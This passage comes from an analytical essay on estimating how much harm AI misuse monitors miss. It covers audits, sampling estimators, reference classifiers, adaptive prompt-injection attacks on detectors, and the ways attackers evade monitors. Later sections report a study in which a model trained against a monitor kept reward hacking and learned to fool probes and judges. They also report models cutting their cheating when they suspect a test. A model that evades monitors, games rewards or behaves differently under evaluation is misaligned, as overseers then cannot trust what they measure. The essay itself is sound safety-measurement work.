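The tutorial *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) treats unverified patients' labels as missing data. The simpler corrections require the labels to be missing at random, meaning that the chance of verification depends only on the test result and other recorded facts. These corrections fail if that chance also depends on the unknown outcome.

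A company that used complaints as its audit would break this condition. If users report 500 unflagged exchanges and five turn out to be harmful, applying that 1% rate to all unflagged exchanges gives about 9,900 misses, roughly a thousand times the true number. Complaints can also lead to an underestimate, because users approved of many of the distorting conversations in the Claude.ai study.

### Training on the monitor's own catches

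Verification bias also affects retraining. Suppose 12 of the 100 harmful exchanges concern poisons, and the monitor flags only two of these but all 88 others. Only two of the 90 reviewed positives then concern poisons, although poisons account for 12% of the harmful exchanges. As explained earlier, the weights of a linear classifier follow the average of its positives, so a monitor retrained on these cases will probably be even worse at recognising poisons. If the company also uses unflagged exchanges as negatives, it will train the monitor on ten poison cases labelled harmless and two labelled harmful.

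Charles Elkan and Keith Noto worked on a milder version of this problem in 2008, known as learning from positive and unlabelled data. The training set has some confirmed positives, and all other cases are unlabelled and may belong to either class. Elkan and Noto assume that every positive has the same chance, c, of getting a label. For any exchange, it follows that

probability of a label = c × probability of harm

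An engineer can train an ordinary classifier to separate labelled from unlabelled exchanges, then estimate the probability of harm by dividing its scores by c, the share of harmful exchanges that get labelled. If c is 45%, an exchange with a score of 0.09 has a 20% probability of harm. The average score of held-out labelled positives estimates c, provided that the features leave no doubt that those cases are positive. If c is the same for all harmful exchanges, dividing by it leaves the ranking unchanged, so treating unlabelled exchanges as harmless does little damage when the monitor only has to rank.

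Reviews of flagged exchanges badly violate the assumption, because every harmful exchange above the threshold gets a label and none below it does. Below the threshold, c is therefore zero, and no correction can recover a probability from it. Positives from a random sample of all traffic would satisfy the assumption, but in the running example a sample of 10,000 would contain one harmful exchange on average.

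David Helmbold, Nick Littlestone and Philip Long introduced the online version of the problem in 1992 and called it apple tasting. A learner must decide which apples to accept, and finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. If it wrongly rejects a whole variety early on, it never gets the evidence to correct the mistake, so it has to taste some apples it expects to be bad. For a monitor, sending an exchange to review is the equivalent of tasting.

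This kind of exploration is slow when harm is rare. If reviewers read a random 1% of unflagged exchanges, they will find the first case of an overlooked harm after about 100 such cases have occurred. At ten cases per million exchanges, that takes ten million exchanges and about 100,000 reviews.

### What a random audit can rule out

A random audit of 10,000 unflagged exchanges has a 90% chance of finding none of the ten misses. An audit that finds none gives an estimate of zero misses, but its result is also consistent with the monitor performing much worse.

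Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, give an exact limit for this situation. They study algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a particular condition. Clinicians read the records of every patient the algorithm selects and of a random sample of the others. If the sample contains no missed patients, the limit is close to the one from the 3 ÷ n rule in the section on test measures.

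If an audit of 10,000 exchanges finds no harmful ones, there could still be up to 295 misses at 95% confidence. Recall could then be as low as 90 ÷ (90 + 295), or 23%. Tang and colleagues use a stricter 97.5% confidence level, which lowers this to 20%. The table shows how the limit depends on audit size, assuming, as before, that ten reviewers read 500 exchanges a day.

| Unflagged exchanges read | Working days for ten reviewers | Chance of finding none of the ten misses | Lowest plausible recall if the audit finds none |
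|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 99% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 90% | 23% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 35% | 76% |

In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) studied the same problem in legal discovery, where lawyers search large collections for relevant documents. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive to sample few documents, because a small sample is less likely to include one they missed.

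Estimates of recall are also too high on average when samples are small. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, including 1,000 of the 4,000 relevant ones, and leaves 100,000 unretrieved. Reviewers then read a sample of 100 documents from each group. The true recall is 25%, but the estimates average 31% over many such samples. This happens because the estimated number of misses is in the denominator of recall, so a sample with too few misses raises the estimate by more than a sample with too many lowers it.

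Webber tested several ways to calculate a confidence interval for recall and found that the usual one, based on the normal distribution, often fails to contain the true value. Webber recommends a method that starts from a weak prior assumption about the share of relevant documents in each group, updates it with the sample, and simulates the range of recall values that remain plausible. In the running example, if an audit of 10,000 exchanges finds no harmful outputs, this method gives an interval of roughly 27% to 100%.

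Random audits are better at detecting large failures. If the monitor had missed 1,000 harmful exchanges instead of ten, the same audit would find about ten of them. An audit of this size is therefore a reasonable check that a monitor is still working and isn't missing a common type of harm, even though it can't distinguish 90% recall from 50%.

### Sampling by score

A company can find more misses by concentrating its reviews on unflagged exchanges with high scores. Suppose eight of the ten misses are in the top 1% of unflagged scores, which contains 9,899 exchanges. Reading a random 5,000 of those exchanges should uncover about four of the misses.

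To estimate the total from an uneven sample, each harmful exchange has to count in proportion to how unlikely the audit was to select it:

estimated misses = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over the harmful exchanges found

Statisticians call this inverse-probability estimate the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Here, each exchange in the top 1% had about a 51% chance of selection, so each miss found there counts as 1.98 misses, and the four found give an estimate of about eight. Importance sampling uses the same formula, but the chance of selection rises smoothly with the score instead of jumping at the edge of a band.

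The estimate is correct on average only if every unflagged exchange has some chance of selection. The other two misses are in the lower 99%. If reviewers read another 5,000 exchanges from that group, they have a 99% chance of finding neither miss, and the total estimate is then about eight. If they find one, it counts as 196 misses, and the estimate jumps to about 204. The estimates average ten across repeated audits, but a company that runs one audit gets only one of them.

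The table compares four ways to spend about 10,000 reviews.

| Exchanges read | Misses found, on average | Standard error of the estimated misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 0.1 | 31 |
| 5,000 from the top 1%, 5,000 from the rest | 4.1 | 20 |
| 1,700 from the top 1%, 8,300 from the rest | 1.4 | 17 |
| All 9,899 in the top 1% | 8 | No valid estimate of the total |

The best audit for finding misses therefore differs from the best audit for counting them. The third row uses Neyman allocation, which minimises the standard error by sampling each band in proportion to its size times the spread of outcomes within it. This assigns most reviews to the lower scores, where each undetected miss adds more uncertainty. Even so, the standard error is larger than the true number of misses.

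Neyman allocation requires knowing roughly where the misses are. Tang and colleagues propose learning this from a small random pilot sample, and using Neyman allocation only if the estimate's variance would be more than 10% larger under simple random sampling. In simulations, this reduced the error when missed patients were concentrated in some risk groups and made little difference otherwise. But they simulated cohorts of 3,000 patients, of whom 5% to 20% had the condition. In the running example, a pilot of 1,000 exchanges spread over five equal score bands would almost certainly find no misses in any of them. The bands would look alike, so the procedure would fall back on simple random sampling.

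All sampling by score assumes that misses score close to the threshold. Under the normal distributions from the previous section, only about four of the ten misses are in the top 1% of scores, although nine are in the top 10%. A harm that the training data did not cover may score no higher than ordinary traffic. The 5,000 reviews in the top 1% would then find 0.05 misses on average, the same as 5,000 reviews anywhere else. The assumption also fails when someone rewrites a request until it resembles ordinary traffic, as the next section explains.

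Concentrating reviews on high scores also weakens the worst-case guarantee. If reviewers check only 5,000 exchanges in the lowest-scoring 99% and find no harmful ones, nearly 600 could still remain there. Recall might then be as low as 13%, compared with a lower limit of 23% for the random audit of 10,000.

### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

If a company knows its monitor's error rates, it can estimate prevalence without reading any exchanges. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978:

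prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

The numerator is the flag rate minus the flag rate that would occur if all traffic were harmless. In the running example, the flag rate is 1.0089%, so the estimate is 0.0089% ÷ 89%, or 0.01%, which is correct.

The formula becomes unstable when the false-positive rate is much larger than the prevalence, because the numerator is then a small difference between two much larger numbers. The table shows the estimate when the company assumes a false-positive rate of exactly 1% but the true rate differs slightly. The true number of harmful exchanges is always 100.

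| True false-positive rate | Flags per million | Estimated harmful exchanges per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98% | 9,889 | −125 |
| 0.99% | 9,989 | −12 |
| 1.00% | 10,089 | 100 |
| 1.01% | 10,189 | 212 |
| 1.02% | 10,289 | 325 |

To reduce the standard error to 20 harmful exchanges per million, the company would have to measure the false-positive rate on about 31 million harmless exchanges. Chance also matters, because the number of false alarms in a million exchanges varies by about 100 even if the false-positive rate is constant.

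The formula works well for common behaviour. If 5% of exchanges showed the behaviour, an error of 0.02 percentage points in the false-positive rate would change the estimate by only about 0.02 points.

For rare harm, a company can avoid the subtraction by reviewing the flags and dividing the number of confirmed cases by the recall. With 90 confirmed cases and 90% recall, the estimated total is 100 cases. But the recall figure usually comes from a test set. If recall on live traffic were 36%, as with the self-harm detector in an earlier section, reviewers would confirm only 36 of the 100 cases, and dividing by 90% would give an estimate of 40.

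### A stronger classifier as the reference

Because human labels are scarce, companies often compare a monitor with a reference classifier, a stronger and more expensive classifier whose verdicts are treated as correct. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses one to evaluate a new monitor at Anthropic. After each response, the system adds a short hidden instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment needs little extra computation.

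On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier. They equal recall only if that classifier finds all the harm, or if self-assessment flags the same share of the harm that classifier misses.

When a monitor and its reference miss the same harm, the monitor's agreement with the reference can be much higher than its true recall. Suppose 30 of 100 harmful exchanges are disguised so that both miss them, and each independently flags 90% of the other 70. The monitor then flags 90% of what the reference flags, but its true recall is 63%. If Anthropic's reference found only half of the harm and self-assessment caught a tenth of the rest, 78% agreement would correspond to a recall of 44%. Nobody has published the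 figures needed to tell whether the real gap is this large.

Claude's training makes it likely to miss some of the same harms as Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model it learned from. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, describes how the stronger model wrote example assessments for Claude to learn from. A second stage of training then rewarded Claude for, among other things, giving priority scores close to the stronger model's.

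In a test of four model sizes, agreement with the reference rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest, again at a 1% false-positive rate. This is good evidence that larger models are better at applying the reference's standard, but not that the standard covers all the harm, since a model that matched the reference perfectly would also repeat its mistakes.

Another experiment removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Recall in the removed category hardly fell, and stayed above 80% for fraud. Self-assessment can therefore recognise some harms missing from its training data. But fraud is a familiar category that a stronger model can label, so the experiment does not cover harms that neither model recognises.

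A reference's false alarms can also distort the results. Suppose a reference has 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate in the running example, so it flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones. A monitor that matched 78% of these flags would leave about 240 unmatched, which could in principle include all 95 harmful exchanges. This problem is less severe for Anthropic's test, because the test includes requests that Claude refused, and requests that look harmful are much more common than harmful exchanges. The 94% figure for high-priority cases is also more relevant to serious harm, though the reference was used to decide which cases had high priority.

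If self-assessment correctly flags a conversation that the reference missed, the comparison counts this as a false alarm, which raises the measured false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. According to 凤凰网, one investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single API customer. Confirmed cases like these give a minimum for what the older monitors missed, regardless of the agreement rate.

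O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, raises a different concern, that a model manipulated into helping must then assess the exchange with the manipulative prompt still in its context. A smaller external classifier interprets the conversation less well, but it is isolated from whatever led the main model to cooperate. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check. That would also help with measurement, because when two monitors fail for different reasons, each is more likely to catch what the other misses.

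### Comparing two monitors on the same traffic

A company can compare the recall of two monitors without knowing how much harm either one missed. If both monitors process the same traffic, the total number of harmful cases is the same for both, so

recall of new monitor ÷ recall of old monitor = cases found by new monitor ÷ cases found by old monitor

Reviewers only have to check the cases that at least one of the monitors flags.

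In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, with separate offline and online evaluations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) summarises a comparison on user-uploaded images. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, so precision would nearly double and recall would stay about the same. The comparison doesn't show what share of abusive images either tool finds, which could be 40% or 95% for both.

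An offline evaluation can measure absolute recall, but only on cases that somebody has already identified. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that OpenAI trained and evaluated a classifier for images of child abuse on data from past cases held by NCMEC. The main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that if the test set resembles real material, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

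Overall recall can hide such a gap. If 10% of abusive images belonged to a group with 61% recall and the rest had 88% recall, overall recall would be 85%. Similarly, a new monitor could find more cases than the old one in one group and fewer in another, with no change in the total. Sampling unflagged cases separately by group would reveal these differences, but each group needs a sample large enough to find misses.

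### Traffic that nobody sampled

No estimator can correct for traffic that could not have been selected. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk that its models would help someone produce known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". At the time, its biological-weapons classifiers were not running on the platforms used by contractors. Anthropic later admitted, in a statement quoted by The Next Web, that it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in the February report. Even a perfect audit of the monitored traffic would have missed the problem, because that traffic did not include the contractors' exchanges.

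The later scan of these exchanges, described in the first section, used only one classifier, Claude Sonnet 5. Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor red-teaming, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. None was clearly concerning, although a few might have both harmless and harmful uses.

Reading all 62 transcripts settles the question for those transcripts. The random 30 came from about 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, so by the exact limit described above, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be concerning. For the unflagged exchanges, the conclusion depends on Sonnet 5's recall. The Next Web mentions no audit of them. Even if reviewers had read 10,000 at random and found nothing harmful, about 40,000 harmful exchanges could still have been among the 133 million. Anthropic's other reasons for thinking the gap caused no harm, such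 as the shortness of most conversations, therefore matter more than an audit of that size would.

Testing a scan on known cases takes less work but gives weaker evidence. Anthropic ran the two-stage scan of 481 million transcripts mentioned in the first section to find tests in which its models had reached the internet. An earlier search had missed a set of transcripts containing one of the four known incidents, and the new scan found all four again. However, a scan that detects only half of such incidents would find four out of four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the scan, so the scan probably finds them more easily than unknown ones.

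### What human reviewers add

Human reviewers can check the reference's labels, and they may recognise a harm that no prompt or policy described. They are most useful where the monitor and the reference disagree. Suppose a reference classifier scans all 989,911 unflagged exchanges in the running example, finds 80% of the misses and has a 0.1% false-positive rate. It would flag about 998 exchanges, eight of them harmful. Ten reviewers could read all 998 in two days, but they would need about 200 days to find one miss by random sampling.

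Human labels contain errors too, and Tang and colleagues' estimates assume that reviewers are always right. If a reviewer overlooks a fifth of the harmful exchanges, the estimated number of misses is a fifth too low. Wrongly labelling harmless exchanges as harmful has a much larger effect. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, reviewers would add ten false misses to a random audit of 10,000 exchanges, and scaling up would turn them into 990. A second reviewer should therefore check every exchange that the first labels harmful, which takes little time because there are so few.

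Webber suggests using the overlaps between several searches as separate groups for sampling. With a monitor and a reference, there are four groups: exchanges that both flag, exchanges that only the monitor flags, exchanges that only the reference flags, and exchanges that neither flags. Reviewing the exchanges that only the monitor flags shows how many of its apparent false alarms are harms that the reference missed. Harms that both classifiers miss can appear only in the group that neither flags. In the example, that group contains two harmful exchanges among 988,913, so reviewers who sample it at random can detect a large number of missed harms but have almost no chance of finding a small number.

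## Adversaries who choose which harmful cases the monitor sees

Audits and test scores describe harmful exchanges that have already happened, but some users react to the monitor. They drop requests that it blocks and repeat the ones that get through, so the monitor partly determines which harmful exchanges come next.

Ordinary classification assumes a fixed distribution of harmful exchanges, p(x | harmful). With attackers, this becomes p(x | harmful, m), where m stands for the monitor and its threshold. If harmful exchanges come in several types, then

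recall = sum over types of (share of the type, given m) × (recall on the type)

Training can raise the recall on each type, but attackers control the shares and shift them towards the types with low recall.

### One weak type among ten

Suppose the 100 harmful exchanges in the running example come equally from ten types of attack. The monitor catches nine of the types 99% of the time and the tenth 10% of the time. Its average recall is (9 × 99% + 10%) ÷ 10, or about 90%. If all the attackers then move to the tenth type, recall falls to 10%.

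| | Equal mix of ten types | Only the tenth type |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 10% |
| Correct flags | 90 | 10 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| All flags | 10,089 | 10,009 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Harmful share of unflagged exchanges | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 11,000 |

The classifier, the prevalence and the false-positive rate are unchanged. The company would probably not notice the drop of 80 flags, because it is smaller than the usual random variation of about 100. Even a partial move lowers recall a lot, to about 55% if half of the harmful exchanges are of the tenth type.

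Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, give the example of a social media detector that has been hardened against one kind of attack and might be 90% accurate on some attacks but only 10% accurate on others. They therefore want detectors to perform well in the worst case as well as on average.

### Classification as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary can alter a malicious case x into x′ at a cost W(x, x′), and gains an amount G if the classifier then lets it pass. Altering the case is worthwhile only if

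W(x, x′) < G

A spammer, for example, won't change an email so much that it no longer sells the product.

They worked out the adversary's best strategy against naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up a separate score for each feature. The adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. Suppose an exchange scores 3 points above the threshold, and getting it through is worth 5 to the attacker. Three changes are available:

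| Change | Reduction in score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 4 |

The attacker makes changes A and B at a cost of 2.5, and the exchange gets through. If the company lowers its threshold by 2 points, the cheapest sufficient set is A and C, which costs 5, more than evasion is worth to the attacker. A lower threshold can therefore deter evasion as well as catch more of the existing cases. The cost rule for thresholds, described earlier, omits this benefit because it treats the scores as fixed.

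Dalvi and colleagues proved that a simple version of the game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. In this version, every alteration either carries the same fixed penalty or is impossible. They left the general case open, and computing an equilibrium would usually be impractical, so they built a classifier that is the best response to an adversary who has adapted to a standard classifier. In their spam experiments, it could do far better than the standard one.

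The analysis assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the adversary knows the classifier exactly, which Dalvi and colleagues call unlikely in practice. Their most durable point is that methods for concept drift don't solve the problem. These methods let a classifier follow data that change over time, but they don't allow the change to depend on the classifier.

### Retraining against a moving target

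Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. If θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use, the model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model, but it need not be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, with illustrative numbers filled in, the true strength of a pattern is 0.2 plus a fifth of the strength the model predicts. Retraining settles at 0.25, where the predicted and true strengths match. The optimum is 0.33, because predicting a stronger pattern makes the outcomes easier to predict.

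Retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and the data don't change too much when the model changes slightly. If either condition fails, retraining may never converge. Similar conditions also ensure that the stable and optimal models are close together. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that a stable model can be far from optimal, and give methods for minimising performative risk directly.

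Attackers can easily break the second condition. Suppose there are two attack types, and a monitor catches 90% of the type that dominated its training data and 50% of the other. Attackers use the type that gets through more often. When the company retrains on last month's cases, they switch to the other type, then switch back after the next retraining. Each new monitor has 90% recall on the data the company built it from but 50% in use. A monitor that caught 75% of each type would protect users better, although it would do worse on every month's test.

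The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Attackers remember what worked and may share it, so a monitor that a company withdraws and later redeploys may face more capable attackers the second time.

### Which estimates lose their basis

Class weighting preserves the mix of past attacks in the training data. If the tenth type supplies 10% of the positives in training, it gets 10% of the weight on harmful examples, and raising the class weight tenfold leaves that share unchanged. Suppose an engineer could instead train a monitor with 80% recall on every type. On a test with the old mix, its recall would be lower than the original monitor's, 80% compared with 90%, but once the attackers had moved to the tenth type, it would catch eight times as many harmful exchanges as the original.

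Cross-validation hides the weakness because every fold has the same mix of types, so recall is about 90% on each. Holding out one type at a time, as described in the section on kernel machines, is more informative if the next new type is about as unfamiliar as the ones held out.

A confidence interval for recall accounts only for sampling error. With 10,000 harmful test cases, the 95% interval in the example runs from 89.5% to 90.7%. Collecting more test cases with the old mix of harms would narrow the interval around 90%, even though recall in deployment was 10%.

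The prevalence correction fails because label shift no longer holds. The correction multiplies the odds of harm for every exchange by the same factor, but in the example a flagged exchange becomes nine times less likely to be harmful and an unflagged one nine times more likely.

When adversaries evade the monitor, estimates of prevalence come out too low. If a company divides its ten confirmed cases by its old recall of 90%, it gets about 11 harmful exchanges per million, down from 100. The company can't tell from these figures alone whether adversaries were deterred or are evading the monitor.

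Auditing cases that score just below the threshold can still work against some attackers. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, an adversary makes the smallest change that evades detection, so altered cases tend to score just below the threshold. But an attacker who switches to a type of harmful case the monitor doesn't recognise may get scores as low as ordinary traffic. A random audit doesn't depend on scores, so its estimate remains valid for the period it covers. After the switch, 10,000 random reviews would find 0.9 misses on average, compared with 0.1 before.

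### Do harmless users adapt?

The false-positive rate depends only on harmless exchanges, so it stays the same when attackers change methods. Dalvi and colleagues accordingly assume in their model that the adversary cannot alter harmless cases. They did not test this assumption, and it can fail in several ways.

Harmless users also react to refusals. A nurse whose question about overdoses gets blocked may reword it or go to another company's chatbot. Either reaction can lower the measured false-positive rate, even though the nurse was inconvenienced. People who want to overload reviewers can also send harmless exchanges that look harmful. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) gives an example in which a tiny change of wording makes a classifier label a harmless sentence about immigration policy as toxic.

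The largest effect probably comes through retraining. Attackers try to resemble ordinary users, so a monitor that learns to catch the new attacks may also flag the people they imitate. If the tenth type resembles 1% of harmless traffic and the retrained monitor flags a fifth of that 1%, it produces about 2,000 extra false alarms per million exchanges.

Attackers can therefore affect the false-positive rate, but a company can remeasure it at any time from the flag rate, which it cannot do with recall.

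### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, while an adaptive test lets the attacker adjust to the defence. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, ran both on a detector for malicious instructions planted in the documents an AI agent reads. The detector scores each sentence using the user's request and the surrounding text. They trained it with a class-balanced loss because harmless sentences far outnumber malicious ones.

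The static attack used a fixed template from the AgentDojo benchmark. The adaptive attacker was a program that repeatedly rewrote its text and tried it on the defended agent, without access to the detector's scores. An attack succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted. The table compares the new detector with some of the other defences in the study, and the last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

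| Defence | Static attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% | 65.8% |
| Segment | 53.8% | 22.9% | 57.1% |
| DataFilter | 12.8% | 33.8% | 64.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% | 44.5% |
| DRIFT | 2.5% | 6.1% | 49.1% |
| New detector | 0.0% | 8.0% | 57.6% |

PIGuard and the new detector both stopped every attack in the static test, so that test could not distinguish them. Against the adaptive attacker, PIGuard let through more than three times as many attacks as the new detector. The class-balanced loss may help the new detector with rare positives, but it did not prevent the share of attacks it missed from rising from 0% to 8%.

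Attackers could also succeed more often than the adaptive results suggest. The adaptive attacker succeeded less often than the fixed template against Segment and when there was no defence. A real attacker could use whichever works better, so each defence should be judged by the worse of its two scores. A more capable attacker might do better still. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attackers defeated most of the published defences they tested.

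Liu and colleagues then made the detector more robust by adding reworded attacks to its training data. A language model wrote the new versions without trying them on the detector, which kept computation low. The added data still helped against the adaptive attacker, whose texts the detector had never seen. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate could fall to zero with a modest drop in completed tasks. But the benefit varied by application. For tasks on the code-hosting site GitHub, the retrained detector blocked much more useful work and stopped few additional attacks. The published curves also show only the best-performing mixtures of original and reworded data, and a company would have to choose its mixture before knowing the attacks.

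Published failure rates can exaggerate the problem. Furniturewala and Zubiaga report that classifiers with 78% to 86% accuracy on ordinary text had almost none on altered text. The near-zero figures appear to cover only the texts whose alteration fooled the classifier, between 33% and 69% of those attempted, so the test set was itself adversarially selected. The attack also used the classifier's internal workings, which outside users of a commercial monitor can't normally see.

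Their proposed repair switches off one attention head, a small component of the network. For one classifier, this restored 70 percentage points of accuracy on the altered texts and only slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary ones. But the altered texts had been optimised against the unrepaired classifier, so the test was static and didn't measure accuracy on texts optimised against the repaired one.

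Chai and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't depend on knowing the attack. A language model rewrites each incoming text several times, the detector scores every version, and the system averages the scores. An attacker has to preserve the meaning, so if the detector catches most ways of expressing it, one deceptive wording has little influence on the average. The defence can't help with a type of harm that the detector misses even in plain words. It also requires a lot of computation in monitoring, because successful evasions are in the unflagged traffic and the system would have to rewrite nearly all exchanges to catch them.

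### Training against a judge

Selection can occur without a human attacker. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that it could solve properly or cheat on. A monitor penalised the model whenever it detected cheating. The monitor was a probe in some runs and a larger language model acting as judge in others. With either monitor, most runs still ended with the model cheating.

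Some features of the cheating responses were correlated with mistakes by the judge. One, a type of added explanation, appeared in 5% of cheating responses without a monitor and in 29% after training against the judge. Another rose from 5% to 21%. Selection would produce these increases, because responses that fooled the judge earned more reward. However, both features were only very weakly correlated with the judge's accuracy (−0.03 each), and the feature with the strongest correlation (−0.12) did not become more common. The study therefore doesn't establish how much of the evasion these features explain.

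Wong and colleagues got clearer evidence from simulated monitors, which they made by flipping a random 10% or 30% of the true labels. These monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit patterns in a real monitor's errors, but random errors have no such patterns. The researchers estimated that under the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8, less than the roughly 1.25 earned by honest attempts.

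The probes failed in two stages. The model first learned to write responses that its probe had always misjudged. Later, its internal activations also changed in ways that lowered the probe's score. A company that uses a probe to penalise a model in training should therefore not assume that the same probe will work on that model after release. A separate monitor not used in training would give a fairer check, especially if its errors differ from the first monitor's.

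### What evasion costs the attacker

Disguising a request can make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by giving Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions under two attacks that had evaded Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and half under the second.

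A loss of this size could defeat the purpose for an attacker who needs expert help with a complicated task. In Dalvi and colleagues' terms, it raises the cost of altering the case. But the loss differed between the two attacks, so an attacker can look for a method with an even smaller loss, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can probably find one. The loss also matters less for harms that need little skill, such as writing abusive messages.

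The time attackers need to find a working method is a more relevant measure of a classifier's resistance than its recall on a fixed set of attacks. Red-teamers found four methods against Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers that could draw at least half-detailed answers to all eight test questions, after an average of 27 self-reported hours. They found only one such method against the single exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours, though one case is too few to estimate the typical effort.

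Red-team discovery rates, which an earlier section compared across systems, are useful for the same reason. In the example with ten types, average recall is 90%, and an attacker who picks a type at random for each attempt gets through after about ten attempts on average. The first success will be with the weak type 91% of the time. A red team would therefore find the weak type within a few dozen attempts, even though it isn't visible in the average. Red teams can still miss weaknesses that take more skill or better tools to find.

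### Retraining from a few examples

A company can also adapt to new types of attack. Tyagi and Heimersheim's probes learned something useful from only one to ten positive examples, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that simple rewordings of known attacks can extend such a small set. Retraining a linear probe takes little computation, so the company could respond within days.

How much retraining helps depends on how quickly the company retrains and how quickly attackers find new weaknesses. Suppose attackers find a new type of harmful output that the monitor detects poorly every 30 days and all switch to it at once. Recall on that type is 10% until the company retrains and 99% afterwards. Average recall is 69% if the company takes ten days to retrain and 93% if it takes two.

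Finding the first cases probably takes longer than retraining. If the running example is one day's traffic and reviewers read 500 random unflagged exchanges a day, they will find a case of the new type about once every 22 days. A company that wants to respond in two days needs faster ways to find cases, such as a different kind of classifier, red-teaming or investigations of suspicious accounts. The training data for each update should also include examples of older attacks, or attackers can return to them.

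### Blocking and silent logging

When a monitor blocks responses, attackers learn which attempts failed. They don't learn this under silent logging, in which the monitor records a flag but lets the response through. In the ten-type example, someone facing a silent monitor gets an answer every time and has no reason to prefer the tenth type. The monitor then continues to flag about 90% of the harmful exchanges, and the company's logs contain examples of attacks that have not yet been adapted to it.

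Silent logging doesn't prevent harm as it happens, so it makes sense when the damage builds up slowly and the company can act later, for example by closing an account. Closing the account also tells the attacker something, but less than blocking a specific answer would, because any of many exchanges could have been the cause. When one answer could contribute to mass casualties, the company should block it even if the attacker learns from the block.

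Experiments by Wong and colleagues indirectly support this trade-off. Monitors that gave the model more information during training suppressed cheating more, but the model also learned to evade them more often. People probing a commercial monitor get far less feedback than a model in training, so the size of the effect may be quite different.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently when it believes it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96% of the runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated,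 according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but objects that Anthropic reported little about how the choices changed.

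peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a direct comparison in one environment that tempted models to cheat. Adding a line that called the environment a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate went only from 57% to 53%. The post calls its results very tentative, and an explicit announcement is a stronger cue than most tests contain.

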